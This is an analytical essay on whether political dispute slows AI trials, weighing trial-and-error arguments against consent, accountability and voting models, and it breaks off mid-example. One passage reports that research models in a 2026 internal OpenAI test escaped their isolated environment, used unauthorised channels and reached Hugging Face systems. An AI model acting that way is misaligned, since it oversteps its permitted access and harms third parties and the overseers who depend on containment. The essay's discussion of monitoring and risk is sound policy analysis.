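# Does political contestation slow AI experimentation? Speed, accountability and consent

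## What counts as an AI experiment, and what contestation and accountability mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) has become a subject of election campaigns, legislation and local protest, and people disagree about how this affects the technology. One camp holds that political conflict slows the trials through which developers learn. It argues that nobody can predict everything an untried system will do, so someone has to run it, watch it fail and correct it. A political fight takes up the attention of the engineers and officials who understand the system, and it makes a visible failure so damaging to them that they stop running useful trials. Errors then stay hidden for longer, and the public that the politicians wanted to protect ends up less safe.

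The other camp accepts that developers learn from failure but asks who is harmed by the failures. A developer who tries out a powerful system on the open internet, or on the public, keeps the knowledge and the profit, while part of the harm falls on people who never agreed to take part and may not know that a trial is under way. These people have no contract with the developer and can seldom stop the trial, so public dispute is often their only way to hold the developer accountable. If dispute slows experimentation, this camp argues, the faster pace had depended on letting other people bear the harm.

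### Where the two claims come from

Both claims are older than modern AI. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the case for trial and error in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter about nuclear power to the magazine *American Scientist* shortly after the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor. He attacked the demand that nobody try anything without a guarantee against mistakes, and wrote that the steam engine would never have passed such a test. His book *Searching for Safety* (1988) developed this theme by contrasting "anticipation", preventing harms before they occur, with "resilience", the capacity to recover from them and learn. Wildavsky usually preferred resilience, though he agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990), a review essay, identifies a weakness in his approach, which adds up benefits and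 harms across a whole society but gives little attention to who gets which.

That question had already come up in engineering ethics. Van de Poel (2015) recounts in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* that Martin and Schinzinger described engineering as a form of social experimentation in a 1983 textbook, and proposed informed consent as the test of whether such an experiment is acceptable. The sociologists Wolfgang Krohn and Johannes Weyer reached a similar view through the study of science and published it first in German, in *Gesellschaft als Labor* (1989), and then in English.

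Krohn and Weyer (1994), in *Society as a laboratory*, write that laboratory scientists may fail without blame, a privilege rare in other occupations, and that this tolerance of mistakes has done much to speed up the growth of knowledge. Society grants the privilege on condition that the work is contained, meaning that scientists can reverse or interrupt it, or that its effects outside the laboratory are small enough to ignore. When engineers find out how a reactor, a pesticide or a weapon behaves by putting it to use, the work is no longer contained, and the risk of scientific error passes to everyone else. Krohn and Weyer call such cases "implicit experiments". One of their examples is Aegis, an air-defence system whose designers could learn how it performed in battle only from battles. In July 1988 an American warship equipped with Aegis shot down an Iranian airliner and killed the 290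 people on board. Investigators blamed human error, but Krohn and Weyer reply that a badly constructed interface between crew and machine is also a human error, made by its designers.

Wildavsky and these critics agree that people can learn some of what they need to know about a technology only by using it or scaling it up. Wildavsky concludes that society should allow more trials, while Krohn and Weyer conclude that it must redistribute responsibility for them.

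### Trials sorted by who can be hurt

An AI experiment is any trial of an AI system whose results nobody knows beforehand. The term covers training runs (the long computations in which a system acquires its abilities from data), internal tests, pilots and public releases. This definition is broader than Krohn and Weyer's, which requires hypotheses about what will happen, arrangements for observing the effects, and an organised research process. Without such a process, they prefer to speak of hazardous evolutionary change. Van de Poel instead calls a technology experimental when there is little operational experience with it, so he would include the introduction of Google Glass, a computer worn as spectacles, but not a new bridge of a familiar design.

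The broader definition suits this dispute because a trial can hurt people whether or not anyone records the results. The stricter one still matters because a company that releases a system without recording its effects imposes the risk without gaining the knowledge that was supposed to justify it, so it cannot defend the release as trial and error.

One objection to calling a public release an experiment is that the word implies more control than any developer has. In the natural sciences, the experimenter stands outside the experiment and controls it. *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems* (2016) points out that nobody is in that position when a new technology enters society. An AI developer is part of the system it has disturbed. It has to keep customers and match rivals, and it may be unable to stop even when it wants to.

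The natural way to sort AI experiments is by containment, which determines who can be hurt. Training runs and closed tests expose almost nobody to the system itself. When DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, a bad result wasted some of DeepMind's computing time. But a large training run needs a data centre. *Lázadnak a mesterséges intelligencia adatközpontjai ellen*, a report in the Hungarian newspaper Népszava on American protests against data centres, lists local opponents' objections to the water use, the load on the grid and the effect on prices. A neighbour whose electricity bill goes up is a third party, someone affected by a trial who is neither the developer nor a user, even though the system itself stayed contained.

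Tests connected to the internet can reach other people's computers. In July 2026 OpenAI ran an internal cybersecurity test on research models. According to Népszava, the models escaped their isolated environment, used unauthorised communication channels and gained access to part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI stressed that it had reduced the usual safeguards for the test. The case is hard to classify by intention, because OpenAI had planned a closed test. It is better to classify experiments by what the system can actually reach, though others sometimes discover this before the developer does.

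Pilots with volunteers put people in contact with the system, but these people can refuse. A company might, for example, ask participants to sign a confidentiality agreement before they talk with an advanced language model. McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, describes this practice and worries that the legal language may frighten participants out of reporting risks. It is hard to tell from published papers how voluntary such studies are. McKee, a researcher at Google DeepMind, examined papers from two major AI conferences between 2021 and 2023. About 9 percent had collected original data from people, and of those only 25.8 percent reported an independent ethical review and 17.5 percent reported consent, whereas psychologists routinely report both. McKee used a language model to produce these counts, and some researchers may have obtained consent without reporting it.

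Public release exposes users of every kind to risk, along with people who never use the product. For example, ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), an Israeli news report, says the governor of Pennsylvania sued the chatbot company Character AI over impersonation of a medical professional and harm to children. A trial is reversible if the developer can stop it and undo its effects. A chatbot company can withdraw its product within the hour, but it cannot take back advice that somebody has already followed. Some developers nonetheless openly treat release as a way to learn. Under this approach, called iterative deployment, they release successive systems in steps and correct each one based on what they learn from its use.

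Few arguments in this dispute hold equally well for all these trials. The case for leaving developers alone is strongest when a failure would stay inside the company, and it weakens as the number of people at risk grows. Examples from closed tests are therefore not enough to justify the same freedom for releases.

### Contestation and accountability

Political contestation is open dispute over whether and how people should develop or use AI. It takes place through elections, legislation, lobbying, litigation, protest and local permits, and is now common in the United States. In *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) reports $72.3 million in 2026 midterm spending by AI-focused super PACs, which are committees that may spend without limit on elections if they stay independent of candidates. She also counts 41 local ballot measures on data centres, 40 of which went against the industry.

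AI developers are divided over regulation and produce some of the contestation that is supposed to be slowing them. Gage attributes $27.9 million of that money to groups that oppose most AI regulation and $44.4 million to groups that want more safeguards. ynet reports that the AI company Anthropic gave about $40 million to organisations linked to a network that favours regulation, while OpenAI pushed for acceleration. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in September 2026 leaders of the major AI companies called for slower development and urgent federal legislation, and that President Trump answered that there was a conspiracy against AI. A month later, Political Wire's *AI Leaders Become a Political Liability* (2026) cited an Axios report that even officials who favour AI wish its founders would stop talking and build their products safely.

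Contestation can produce regulation, which can later be reversed. In *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, published in The Regulatory Review, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser describe rules as the product of political give-and-take over time. That process can loosen rules as well as tighten them. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser cite the European Commission's plan to revise its AI Act, which commentators traced to pressure from the Trump administration. Contestation can also leave the law unchanged. In 2025, ynet reports, AI companies promoted a clause that would have barred American states from enforcing their own AI rules for ten years, an attempt at preemption (federal law overriding state law). The Senate rejected it 99 to 1. Anyone who says that politics slowed a trial should therefore specify whether the dispute itself or a resulting rule caused the delay, because repealing the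 rule would remove only the second kind of delay.

Accountability is narrower. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens 2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor, in which the actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can be a fine, an order or just bad publicity. For Bovens, consequences must be possible, because otherwise the actor is merely supplying information, but they need not be imposed. The forum does not have to be the actor's superior, and the duty does not have to come from law, since he allows for voluntary audits.

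Bovens wrote about public authorities in the European Union, but his definition of accountability can be applied to companies without much trouble. It excludes several things that are also called accountability. A developer that publishes its test results is transparent, but it isn't accountable until some body can question those results and act on the answers. Consulting residents before a pilot is participation. Requiring a developer to obtain a licence before a trial is control, because accountability in this sense concerns past conduct, even if people who expect to answer for a decision tend to decide more carefully. *Two Concepts of Accountability*, a separate paper by Bovens, distinguishes accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. An executive who promises to run an accountable company is claiming the virtue, but outsiders can check only for the mechanism.

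Accountability and contestation can each exist without the other. If a company's internal auditor makes a team explain why a test went wrong, finds that the team ignored procedure and suspends the project, all the parts of accountability are present, even though no voter hears of it. A campaign advertisement attacking an AI company doesn't oblige anyone to explain anything, and voters may reject a data centre without hearing any account of its owner's conduct. So evidence that public conflict does damage is not evidence against accountability. But an internal auditor can't fully replace public conflict, because the auditor works for the company and third parties have no say in the audit.

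### Delay, diversion and deterrence

The complaint that politics slows AI usually groups together effects that have little in common. A typical opinion column, PJ Media's *Tech Leaders and Economists Push Back Against AI Alarmism* (2026), predicts that Congress will strangle AI with legislation and that federal agencies will spend years writing regulations that make it less useful, though it also says a pause may be necessary. The two predictions describe different kinds of damage, without evidence that either has happened.

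Political contestation can affect AI experiments through delay, diversion and deterrence. Suppose a hospital plans to try an AI system for reading X-rays in March, but waits until September because the state legislature opens hearings on medical AI. The hearings have delayed the trial. They have also diverted skilled staff if two of the engineers who were to run the trial spend the summer preparing testimony. If a second hospital sees all this and never drafts a proposal, the hearings have deterred an experiment.

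Delay is the easiest to document, because a delayed trial has a planned date and an actual one. Technical projects run late for many reasons, so to judge whether opposition contributed, an investigator has to compare the delay with delays in similar trials that met no opposition. The available counts are often too coarse for this. Népszava cites a count by Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, of at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion "blocked or delayed" in the first quarter of 2026. This combines projects that may open six months late with projects that will never open, which is a much greater loss. Data centres are also only an input to AI experiments, so a late one holds up a training run only if the developer cannot find computing power elsewhere.

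Diversion of attention does not show up as a missed date, so demonstrating it requires records of how engineers, managers and officials spent their time, and some idea of what they would have done otherwise. Campaign spending is a poor proxy, since a donor's $25 million takes no engineer away from a test. The direction of the effect is also in dispute. In *The AI distraction machine*, Mulgan (2026) argues that industry-backed ethics centres and safety initiatives draw away bright people who might otherwise be working on enforceable rules. If he is right, these centres and initiatives have absorbed some of the attention missing from both technical work and government.

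Deterrence is the hardest to establish, because a trial that nobody proposed does not appear in any register. A count of delayed projects will miss it, and the count may even fall as deterrence increases, since only confident applicants still apply. Investigators have to compare jurisdictions or periods with more and less conflict, or obtain plans that companies abandoned. According to Short, Wildavsky made a similar claim about American liability law, blaming it for diverting money into insurance and for keeping new products off the market. Short answered that the same law had failed to deter companies from conduct that caused slow-developing injuries. A figure for deterred trials would be incomplete without a description of those trials, because the law is meant to stop reckless ones.

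All of these effects also have non-political causes. A developer may postpone a release because its own tests went badly, or move engineers to safety work because it fears what it has built. After the appeals of September 2026, this is a real possibility. If a company's chief executive has asked for a slower schedule, a delay there is weak evidence that politics imposed it.

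## The argument that political debate crowds out technical learning

People who blame politics for slowing AI rarely spell out their reasoning. Set out as premises, it goes like this:

1. AI systems become safe and useful mainly because people try them, see them fail and correct them.
2. Engineers, managers and officials have a limited amount of attention.
3. Political dispute uses up some of that attention, and it makes a visible failure costly for whoever is responsible.
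4. Political dispute therefore reduces how much people learn about AI.

Writers have defended the claim about trial and error at length since the 1970s. Political scientists and economists also have good reasons to think that fear of blame discourages trials, though hardly any of their research concerns AI. The claim about lost attention has the least evidence.

### Trial and error

In his 1979 letter, Wildavsky called the demand for guarantees against mistakes "trial without error". He preferred to let people make mistakes and correct them. The first models of a machine are unreliable and the pioneers bear the consequences, but later builders benefit from the corrections. Fewer trials leave more errors uncorrected. Proving beforehand that no harm will occur also takes many resources, since the investigator has to rule out one hypothetical harm after another. That leaves society with fewer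 resources for the harms that nobody imagined.

*Searching for Safety* turned this into a theory, which Short reduces to three principles. People can never be certain what an action will lead to. The same acts and objects produce both safety and harm, so a ban that removes a danger may also remove some protection. And a whole system stays stable only if its parts take risks, which Wildavsky called the "rule of sacrifice". He concluded that society should judge a technology by its net benefit, not by whether it does any harm. Nuclear power gave him an example of ineffective precautions. Wildavsky and Nichols, in *Nuclear Power Regulation*, point out that a reactor's safety systems can interfere with one another, so adding more may not make the reactor safer.

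People who quote Wildavsky's theory tend to leave out the conditions he attached to it. He preferred prevention where people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. He wanted many separate organisations to run the trials, and he wanted society to sample the unknown "in small doses". In the letter he said he would want to limit nuclear power if it looked likely to dominate the energy industry. AI meets these conditions unevenly. A pilot in one hospital is a small dose, but a chatbot that a company releases worldwide on a single day isn't. Every copy of that chatbot also has the same faults, so one copy can't serve as a backup for another, because a backup protects a system only if it fails independently of the part it replaces.

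Short doubts that safety owes so much to experience. Many hazards came to light because scientists studied them and governments monitored public health, and Short thinks a society that wants to be safer should invest mainly in basic science. He also questions Wildavsky's assumption that a corporation's short-term interests fit with the kind of trial and error that improves safety. He says this assumption has seldom survived empirical inquiry. The first premise is true if it means that people can't make a complex system safe without trying it, but Short's objections give strong reason to doubt that safety comes mostly from trying it.

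### Permission by default and iterative deployment

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst who draws on Wildavsky, argues from the value of trial and error that the burden of proof should fall on those who want to restrict a new technology. In *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017), an essay for the technology-policy blog Technology Liberation Front, he defines "permissionless innovation" as a policy of allowing experiments with new technologies by default. Unless somebody makes a compelling case that an invention will bring serious harm, its developers may continue, and society deals with any problems later.

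Thierer bases this policy on five claims: innovation is the most important determinant of long-term human well-being; people learn through continued trial and error; restrictions should be a last resort; regulators should act on evidence of concrete harm rather than worst-case hypotheticals; and flexible remedies after the fact are almost always better than rigid rules set in advance. Only the claim about trial and error concerns learning, and a reader can accept it without accepting the rest. Someone who cares most about learning might, for instance, support a rule set in advance that requires every developer to record and publish what a trial reveals. Thierer also admits that there is no widely shared definition of technological harm, which is awkward for his position because he allows exceptions only when there is a compelling case that serious harm will occur.

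Thierer (2025) has since applied the idea to AI in *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium*, which proposed to a committee of the US House of Representatives a "learning period" during which governments would hold off on regulating AI. The Regulatory Review's *How Congress Can Rescue AI Innovation from a 50-State Maze* (2025) also calls trial and error the best way to govern new technologies, but recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test products under a regulator's supervision with some rules relaxed.

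OpenAI makes a version of this argument in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company used to expect artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that can match people at intellectual work in general), to arrive in a single jump. It therefore thought it safest to treat weak systems with more caution than they seemed to need, which is why it at first withheld its language model GPT-2. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, and says that using each one teaches developers how to make the next one safe and that releasing them in stages gives society time to adapt. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* reported that most AI makers had come to agree with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that releasing AI to the general public is the best way to discover its misuses.

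OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) is more guarded in its wording. It describes a model trained to work on its own for long periods, which OpenAI first gave to a limited group of its staff. They saw failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions rather than each action separately, and then restored limited access. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, so developers must combine testing with close monitoring and the ability to pause or reverse a deployment.

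This is useful evidence for the first premise, though it comes from the company's own account. The developers quickly learned something from use that they had not learned from tests. But the users were a small group inside the company, so the episode supports a cautious first stage and can't show how much more the developers would have learned from a public release.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objected that the company's earlier document tips it towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). That would place the burden of proof where Thierer places it. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thezvi calls the document strong given its assumptions but disagrees with several of them. The assumption of gradual progress matters most to the argument from learning, because it is the reason to think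 that lessons from one system will apply to the next.

### Errors that nobody can correct

The philosopher Nick Bostrom explained in *Existential Risks* (2002) why trial and error can't be a general policy. He defined an existential risk as one whose outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Because nobody could learn from such an outcome, Bostrom concluded that people have to act before it happens instead of waiting to limit the damage afterward.

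Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply this reasoning to AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that engineers can fail and try again until an AI system is capable of killing everyone, but that after this point their methods have to work the first time, on a system unlike any they have been able to test. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to building a space probe, which engineers can't retrieve for repairs after launch.

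Trial and error also works poorly for some errors far less serious than extinction. *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse 1988), a study of how the United States regulated risky technologies, lists four obstacles. A trial may put a very large area, or the whole globe, at risk. Its effects may be partly or wholly irreversible. Evidence of harm may arrive late, as with the pesticide DDT, whose effects took about 25 years to establish. There may also be too many possible hazards to monitor them all. A chatbot's wrong answer to an arithmetic question raises none of these difficulties, but if years of talking to chatbots changed how children learn to read, the evidence would come late and the harm might be hard to undo.

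Defenders of trial and error can reply that most AI failures so far have been small and recoverable. Developers have withdrawn products, corrected faults and carried on, and a policy designed for extinction risks would have forbidden all of this. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to treat every trial as a threat to humanity, but a weaker one to Bostrom, because a long run of small failures only loosely limits the chance of a fatal one. Suppose each of a thousand trials carried an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of an unsurvivable error. The chance of surviving them all would be 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent, yet people who had survived the first two hundred would have seen only recoverable failures.

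The calculation assumes that the risk stays the same from trial to trial. If developers learn from each small failure how to prevent the large one, the risk falls and the thousand trials may be worth running. The risk may rise, however, if each new system is more powerful and the old lessons apply poorly to it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the lessons to fail at the critical point, while OpenAI expects them to help. Still, OpenAI describes what it learns from earlier models as useful but not definitive for later ones, and says a future model's risks may become unacceptable even relative to its benefits. OpenAI would then probably test the model in secure settings or restrict it to trusted users.

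Morone and Woodhouse also looked for a middle course, and found that regulators had partly followed one. Regulators protected against the worst outcome, assumed the worst where they were uncertain, tested deliberately instead of waiting to learn from experience, and set priorities among hazards. The accident at Three Mile Island exposed bad management, design faults and mistakes by operators. Yet the average radiation dose to residents within fifty miles was less than 1 percent of what they received from natural sources in a year. Morone and Woodhouse acknowledge that luck may explain part of the American record, and they wrote in 1988 about technologies quite unlike AI. Still, their book shows that people can accept trial and error without relying on it for the largest errors. The first premise still holds, but only for trials whose worst plausible outcome people could survive and correct.

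### Who has lost the attention?

Nobody disputes that attention is limited. In his letter, Wildavsky quotes the economist Herbert Simon, who in 1968 listed the scarcity of human attention among the reasons people can't think everything out before they act. But Simon was comparing experience with prior analysis, not complaining about politics. The argument still needs evidence that political disputes take up time technical staff would otherwise have spent learning.

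No published study appears to have measured how much political debate takes away from technical learning, so people on both sides are guessing. Large developers employ lobbyists and lawyers to handle disputes, which should protect most engineers' time, although a few senior researchers may testify or brief officials because they know the most. A small firm without a legal department probably loses more time, and a government office may too if the same few people run its AI pilots and answer the legislature's questions about them.

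Industry groups often describe political criticism as a distraction. The best-known example is Leading the Future, a super PAC whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. At its launch in August 2025, its leaders, Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, told the Wall Street Journal of "a vast force out there that's looking to slow down AI deployment", as Fortune (2025) reported. Two months later, in Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025), they promised to challenge "misinformation being spread by ideological groups". In a January statement quoted by the newsletter HR NEWS (2026), they warned that lawmakers can't afford to be "distracted by demagoguery". In Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems* (2026), Vlasto praised policymakers "who believe in putting the politics and extremes aside".

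These statements come from political operatives whose committee exists to influence elections, and they are about lawmakers, voters and the pace of deployment. None of them describes political debate taking engineers away from testing. They are good evidence of how part of the industry sees its critics, but very weak evidence that political debate crowds out technical learning.

The legal scholar Kevin Frazier makes a more careful version of the complaint in *Why academic debates about AI mislead lawmakers*, a 2025 opinion column. He argues that legislators spend hearings on whether AI might wake up and take over the world, and neglect job losses, retraining and the use of AI in particular industries. As a result, he says, they either do nothing or pass laws too broad to mean anything. Frazier gives no count of hearings or bills. He also blames academics for distracting politicians, whereas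 in the crowding-out argument politicians distract technical people. He wants legislators to give more attention to the concerns of ordinary voters, so if he is right, the problem is the subject of the political debate rather than its existence.

Scarce attention can also be a reason to welcome political dispute. Morone and Woodhouse report that American industry was using more than sixty thousand chemicals, and that officials who examined them one at a time would neglect many. A campaign can draw attention to a hazard that specialists overlooked. It can just as easily draw attention to a lurid danger that is unlikely to occur, which is Frazier's complaint. Some campaigning takes no specialists away from technical work, because it mainly occupies people who make videos. For example, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about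 the dangers of AI, has funded 30 projects to make content about AI safety.

### Blame for visible failure

The claim that political dispute punishes failure has better support. R. Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians usually care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters react more strongly to a loss than to an equal gain. For example, an official who approves an AI pilot in a benefits office will get little credit from claimants if it cuts waiting times, but will be named in the newspapers if it wrongly stops payments to two hundred families.

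In *The Blame Game* (2011), Christopher Hood describes three ways officials protect themselves from blame. They can change how they present events, who is formally responsible, or what the organisation does. The last matters most for experiments. Officials may follow a written protocol so closely that nobody can fault them for the result, copy other agencies, or stop offering a service that could go wrong. Of these, only stopping the service reduces the number of trials. An agency that copies its neighbours still runs a trial but learns little from it, because the neighbours have already tried the same thing.

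Weaver and Hood wrote about government, so applying their work to AI companies requires a further inference. Developers don't face voters, but they do face courts, regulators and customers who read the news. They also have non-political reasons to fear failure, such as a rival's better product or an investor's impatience. Political dispute adds to these pressures, but nobody has worked out by how much.

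The economist Gustavo Manso showed in *Motivating Innovation* (2011) why punishment for early failure is so damaging to exploration. In his model, a worker has two periods and can use either a familiar method with a known chance of success or a new one whose chance is unknown. Suppose the familiar method works half the time, while the new one is equally likely to be a good method that works 80 percent of the time or a bad one that works 10 percent of the time. On the first attempt the new method succeeds with a probability of only 45 percent, so it looks like the worse choice. But the worker learns from the result. If the new method succeeds, it is probably the good one, its chance of succeeding again rises to about 72 percent, and the worker keeps it. If it fails, the worker goes back to the familiar method. The expected number of successes over both periods is then

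0.45 + (0.45 × 0.72) + (0.55 × 0.50) ≈ 1.05,

compared with 1.00 for a worker who uses the familiar method twice. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show how small the advantage of exploring can be. The new method raises the chance of an early failure from 50 to 55 percent. If the worker's superiors punish an early failure by as much as one success is worth, they wipe out the whole advantage of 0.05, and with any harsher penalty the worker will stick to the familiar method. Manso proved more generally that an employer who wants exploration should tolerate early failure, or even reward it, and pay for success in the long run.

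Florian Ederer and Manso later tested the idea in a laboratory, where participants ran a simulated lemonade stand. Some earned money only from the profits of later rounds, so early losses cost them nothing. They explored more and found better ways to run the business than participants who earned a share of the profits throughout.

Manso's result provides the clearest mechanism for the crowding-out argument, but it doesn't show how much failure the public should tolerate. In the model, the employer chooses to pay for the worker's failures in return for later profits, and nobody outside the firm is harmed. The result therefore supports leniency only towards closed tests. The incentive to explore would remain largely intact if the public punished careless releases but ignored failed internal tests.

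### Party loyalty and the reading of results

People learn from a trial only if they read its results correctly, and political identity can interfere with this. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Dan Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults a table of results to interpret. In one version, 223 patients who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 who did not use it got better and 21 got worse. The cream appeared to do harm, because 75 percent of users improved compared with 84 percent of non-users. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as the effect of a ban on carrying concealed handguns, or saw the columns swapped, which reversed the correct answer.

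People with better mathematical skills did better on the skin cream question, whatever their politics. On the handgun question, they were much more likely to find the correct answer when it suited their party, and they disagreed along party lines more than less skilled participants did. Attempts to repeat the study have had mixed results, especially on whether mathematical skill makes the bias worse.

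Toby Bolsen and James Druckman studied a related problem in *Counteracting the Politicization of Science* (2015). They define politicization as attempts to exploit the normal uncertainty of science to cast doubt on findings that scientists agree on. In their survey experiments on carbon nanotubes and fracking, such messages weakened the effect of telling people about a scientific consensus. Warning people beforehand that others might politicize the subject reduced the damage, and so did correcting the messages afterwards, though less reliably. This suggests that people can limit the distortion without ending the dispute.

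It is unclear how far these results apply to AI, where opinions do not yet divide neatly by party. Axios reports that Leading the Future, which seeks to elect candidates from both parties, endorsed three Democrats who have all called for AI to be regulated. But there are signs that positions are hardening. Industry-backed super PACs call people who worry about AI safety "doomers", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, and Axios found that "AI safety" had come to mean different things to different speakers. Elon Musk, for example, used it to mean removing restrictions on what a chatbot may say. If AI becomes as partisan as guns, voters and legislators may misread the results of trials and continue or cancel the wrong ones. Engineers who read their own test logs are less likely to make this mistake, because most of what they read has no obvious connection to a party.

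### Objections to the experiment itself

People may also dislike a trial simply because it is a trial. The main evidence comes from *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, which Michelle Meyer and colleagues published in PNAS in 2019. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a safety checklist. Some participants read that he would print it on every doctor's badge, and others that he would hang it on a poster in every room. A third group read that he would randomly assign patients to one of the two, see which saved more lives, and then adopt that one for everybody. Participants rated how appropriate the decision was.

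Participants tended to accept either arrangement when the director imposed it on everyone without evidence, but to object when he compared the two. Meyer and colleagues found this pattern across 16 studies with 5,873 participants, covering nine topics, including the design of self-driving vehicles. The pattern was as strong among educated and scientifically literate people, and among professionals in the relevant field. Some participants thought the director needed consent to impose a policy on half the patients but not on all of them. Others assumed experts already knew, or ought to know, which arrangement was better, but neither belief explained the whole effect.

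Robert Mislavsky and colleagues proposed a less troubling explanation. If some people dislike badges and others dislike posters, both groups will dislike an experiment that includes both, even though nobody objects to experiments as such. Patrick Heck, Meyer and colleagues responded in 2020 by asking the same people to rate each policy and the experiment. A substantial share still rated the experiment below the policy they liked least. All these participants were rating imaginary cases, without having to act on their answers or live with the consequences. The policies were also harmless by design, so the studies can't show that people are unreasonable when they object to trials of a powerful AI system that might hurt them.

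Fear of blame can push officials away from experiments. A city that puts an untested AI tutor in half its schools, chosen by lottery, may provoke more anger than a city that puts the same tutor in all of them. A cautious politician would then choose the full rollout, which exposes twice as many children and makes it much harder to find out whether the tutor works. Anyone counting AI deployments would see no slowdown, even though people would have learned less about whether the technology works.

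### Does less learning follow?

What people learn about AI depends on how many trials they run, how well they record the results, and whether anyone acts on them. The evidence on blame suggests that dispute can reduce the number of trials, and Meyer's studies suggest that it can push officials towards badly designed ones. But a developer who faces no dispute may also keep poor records or ignore bad results, and outside scrutiny might correct that. The argument holds only if dispute prevents more learning than it adds, and its premises include no such comparison. Theorists have also described how voting itself can produce too few trials, even without distraction or blame.

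Wildavsky himself gave a reason to think that societies learn through politics. He wrote in the letter that democracy works by removing officials who have failed, which he treated as the same method of eliminating error that scientists use. By that reasoning, American states that pass different AI laws are running decentralised trials of regulation. A federal moratorium on such laws would stop these trials, even though its supporters argue for trial and error. They could answer that the effects of each trial spread beyond the state, because a company that operates nationally has to obey all the laws at once and is harmed by every state's mistakes.

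That answer is more persuasive if the harm comes from not knowing which rules will apply. *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* (Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen, 2026) finds mixed evidence that EU technology regulation has reduced innovation, and more consistent evidence that regulatory uncertainty discourages investment, especially by smaller firms. A company can plan its trials more easily around a strict rule that is likely to last than around a rule that one super PAC is spending millions to overturn and another is spending millions to save.

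## Why people who decide by vote may try too little

Voters may reject a trial that would benefit them as a group, even if they would follow it closely and blame nobody if it failed. The economist Bruno Strulovici (2010), in *Learning While Voting*, traced this to voters' fear of being outvoted later. People often find out whether a reform suits them only by living with it, and the majority may then keep one that harms them or end one that benefits them. Both risks make a trial less attractive, so a majority tries less than would maximise total welfare.

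### Strulovici's model

In the model, an odd number of people vote continually, by simple majority, between a safe option and a risky one. The safe option pays everyone the same steady amount, s. The risky option pays some people, the winners, at random moments, averaging g per unit of time, where g is greater than s, and pays the others nothing. Each person's chance of being a winner is independent of everyone else's outcome. Everyone starts with the same probability p of being a winner, and everyone knows this. Payments are public, so a person's first payment proves to the whole group that she is a winner. People who have received nothing become steadily more pessimistic. People learn only while the group uses the risky option. Once the group returns to the safe option, no new information arrives, so it has no reason to switch back.

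Someone who decides alone and looks only at the immediate payoff will stop when pg falls below s, which means when p falls below s/g. If she also takes the future into account, she continues for longer, because she may discover that she is a winner and collect g from then on. She stops at

p = μs / (μg + g − s),

where μ is the rate at which she discounts the future divided by the rate at which payments reach a winner. In one of his numerical examples, Strulovici sets s at 1, g at 10 and μ at 0.1. The short-sighted person then stops when her chance of being a winner falls to 10 percent, and the far-sighted one at 1 percent.

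Strulovici proves that the group has only one equilibrium, once he rules out votes that nobody would have reason to cast. As long as people who haven't yet gained are in the majority, they stop the trial at a higher p than any one of them would if she made every decision alone. With the same numbers and 17 voters, eight of them known winners, the others stop when p reaches 2.5 percent. As the group grows without limit, the stopping point rises towards 10 percent, which is where they would stop if learning had no value.

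A planner who maximised total welfare would never stop experimenting before the majority does, and would usually continue longer. The planner controls all later decisions, so they can act on whatever the trial reveals. The planner also counts the gains of people already known to benefit, which the unsure majority ignores.

Strulovici describes two dangers for voters: the "loser trap", in which the winners make the trial permanent, and "winner frustration", in which the others end it. Changing a fixed voting threshold reduces one danger only by increasing the other. If continuing requires unanimity, nobody can fall into the loser trap, but a single unlucky voter can end a trial that benefits everyone else. The group can match the planner by committing at the start to a threshold that rises over time, because a worthwhile reform should produce more winners the longer it runs. This may fail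 if voters can choose the next threshold as they go along, because those who are still unsure will choose one that suits them.

All this assumes that the news voters receive is good. Strulovici also considers a reform that brings steady benefits but occasionally does serious damage to the people it is bad for. In that case the majority may stop too early or too late, because people who haven't yet been hurt ignore those who have. Many AI products are closer to this case. A chatbot is useful to most of its users every day, and the occasional news is about someone it has harmed. Strulovici's work therefore doesn't prove that voters always try too little. Voters' fears are also weaker if a technology tends to be either good for everyone or bad for everyone, since a voter then has less reason to expect a majority with opposite interests.

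### An illustration with three people

An invented example shows how this result arises. Three people can try a technology for two periods, which they value equally. Each person has an independent 0.25 chance of gaining 2.2 per period, and otherwise loses 1 per period. After the first period, they all learn whether they are winners or losers. Without the technology, everyone gets zero.

Take first a person who decides only for herself. In the first period she expects

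(0.25 × 2.2) − (0.75 × 1) = −0.20.

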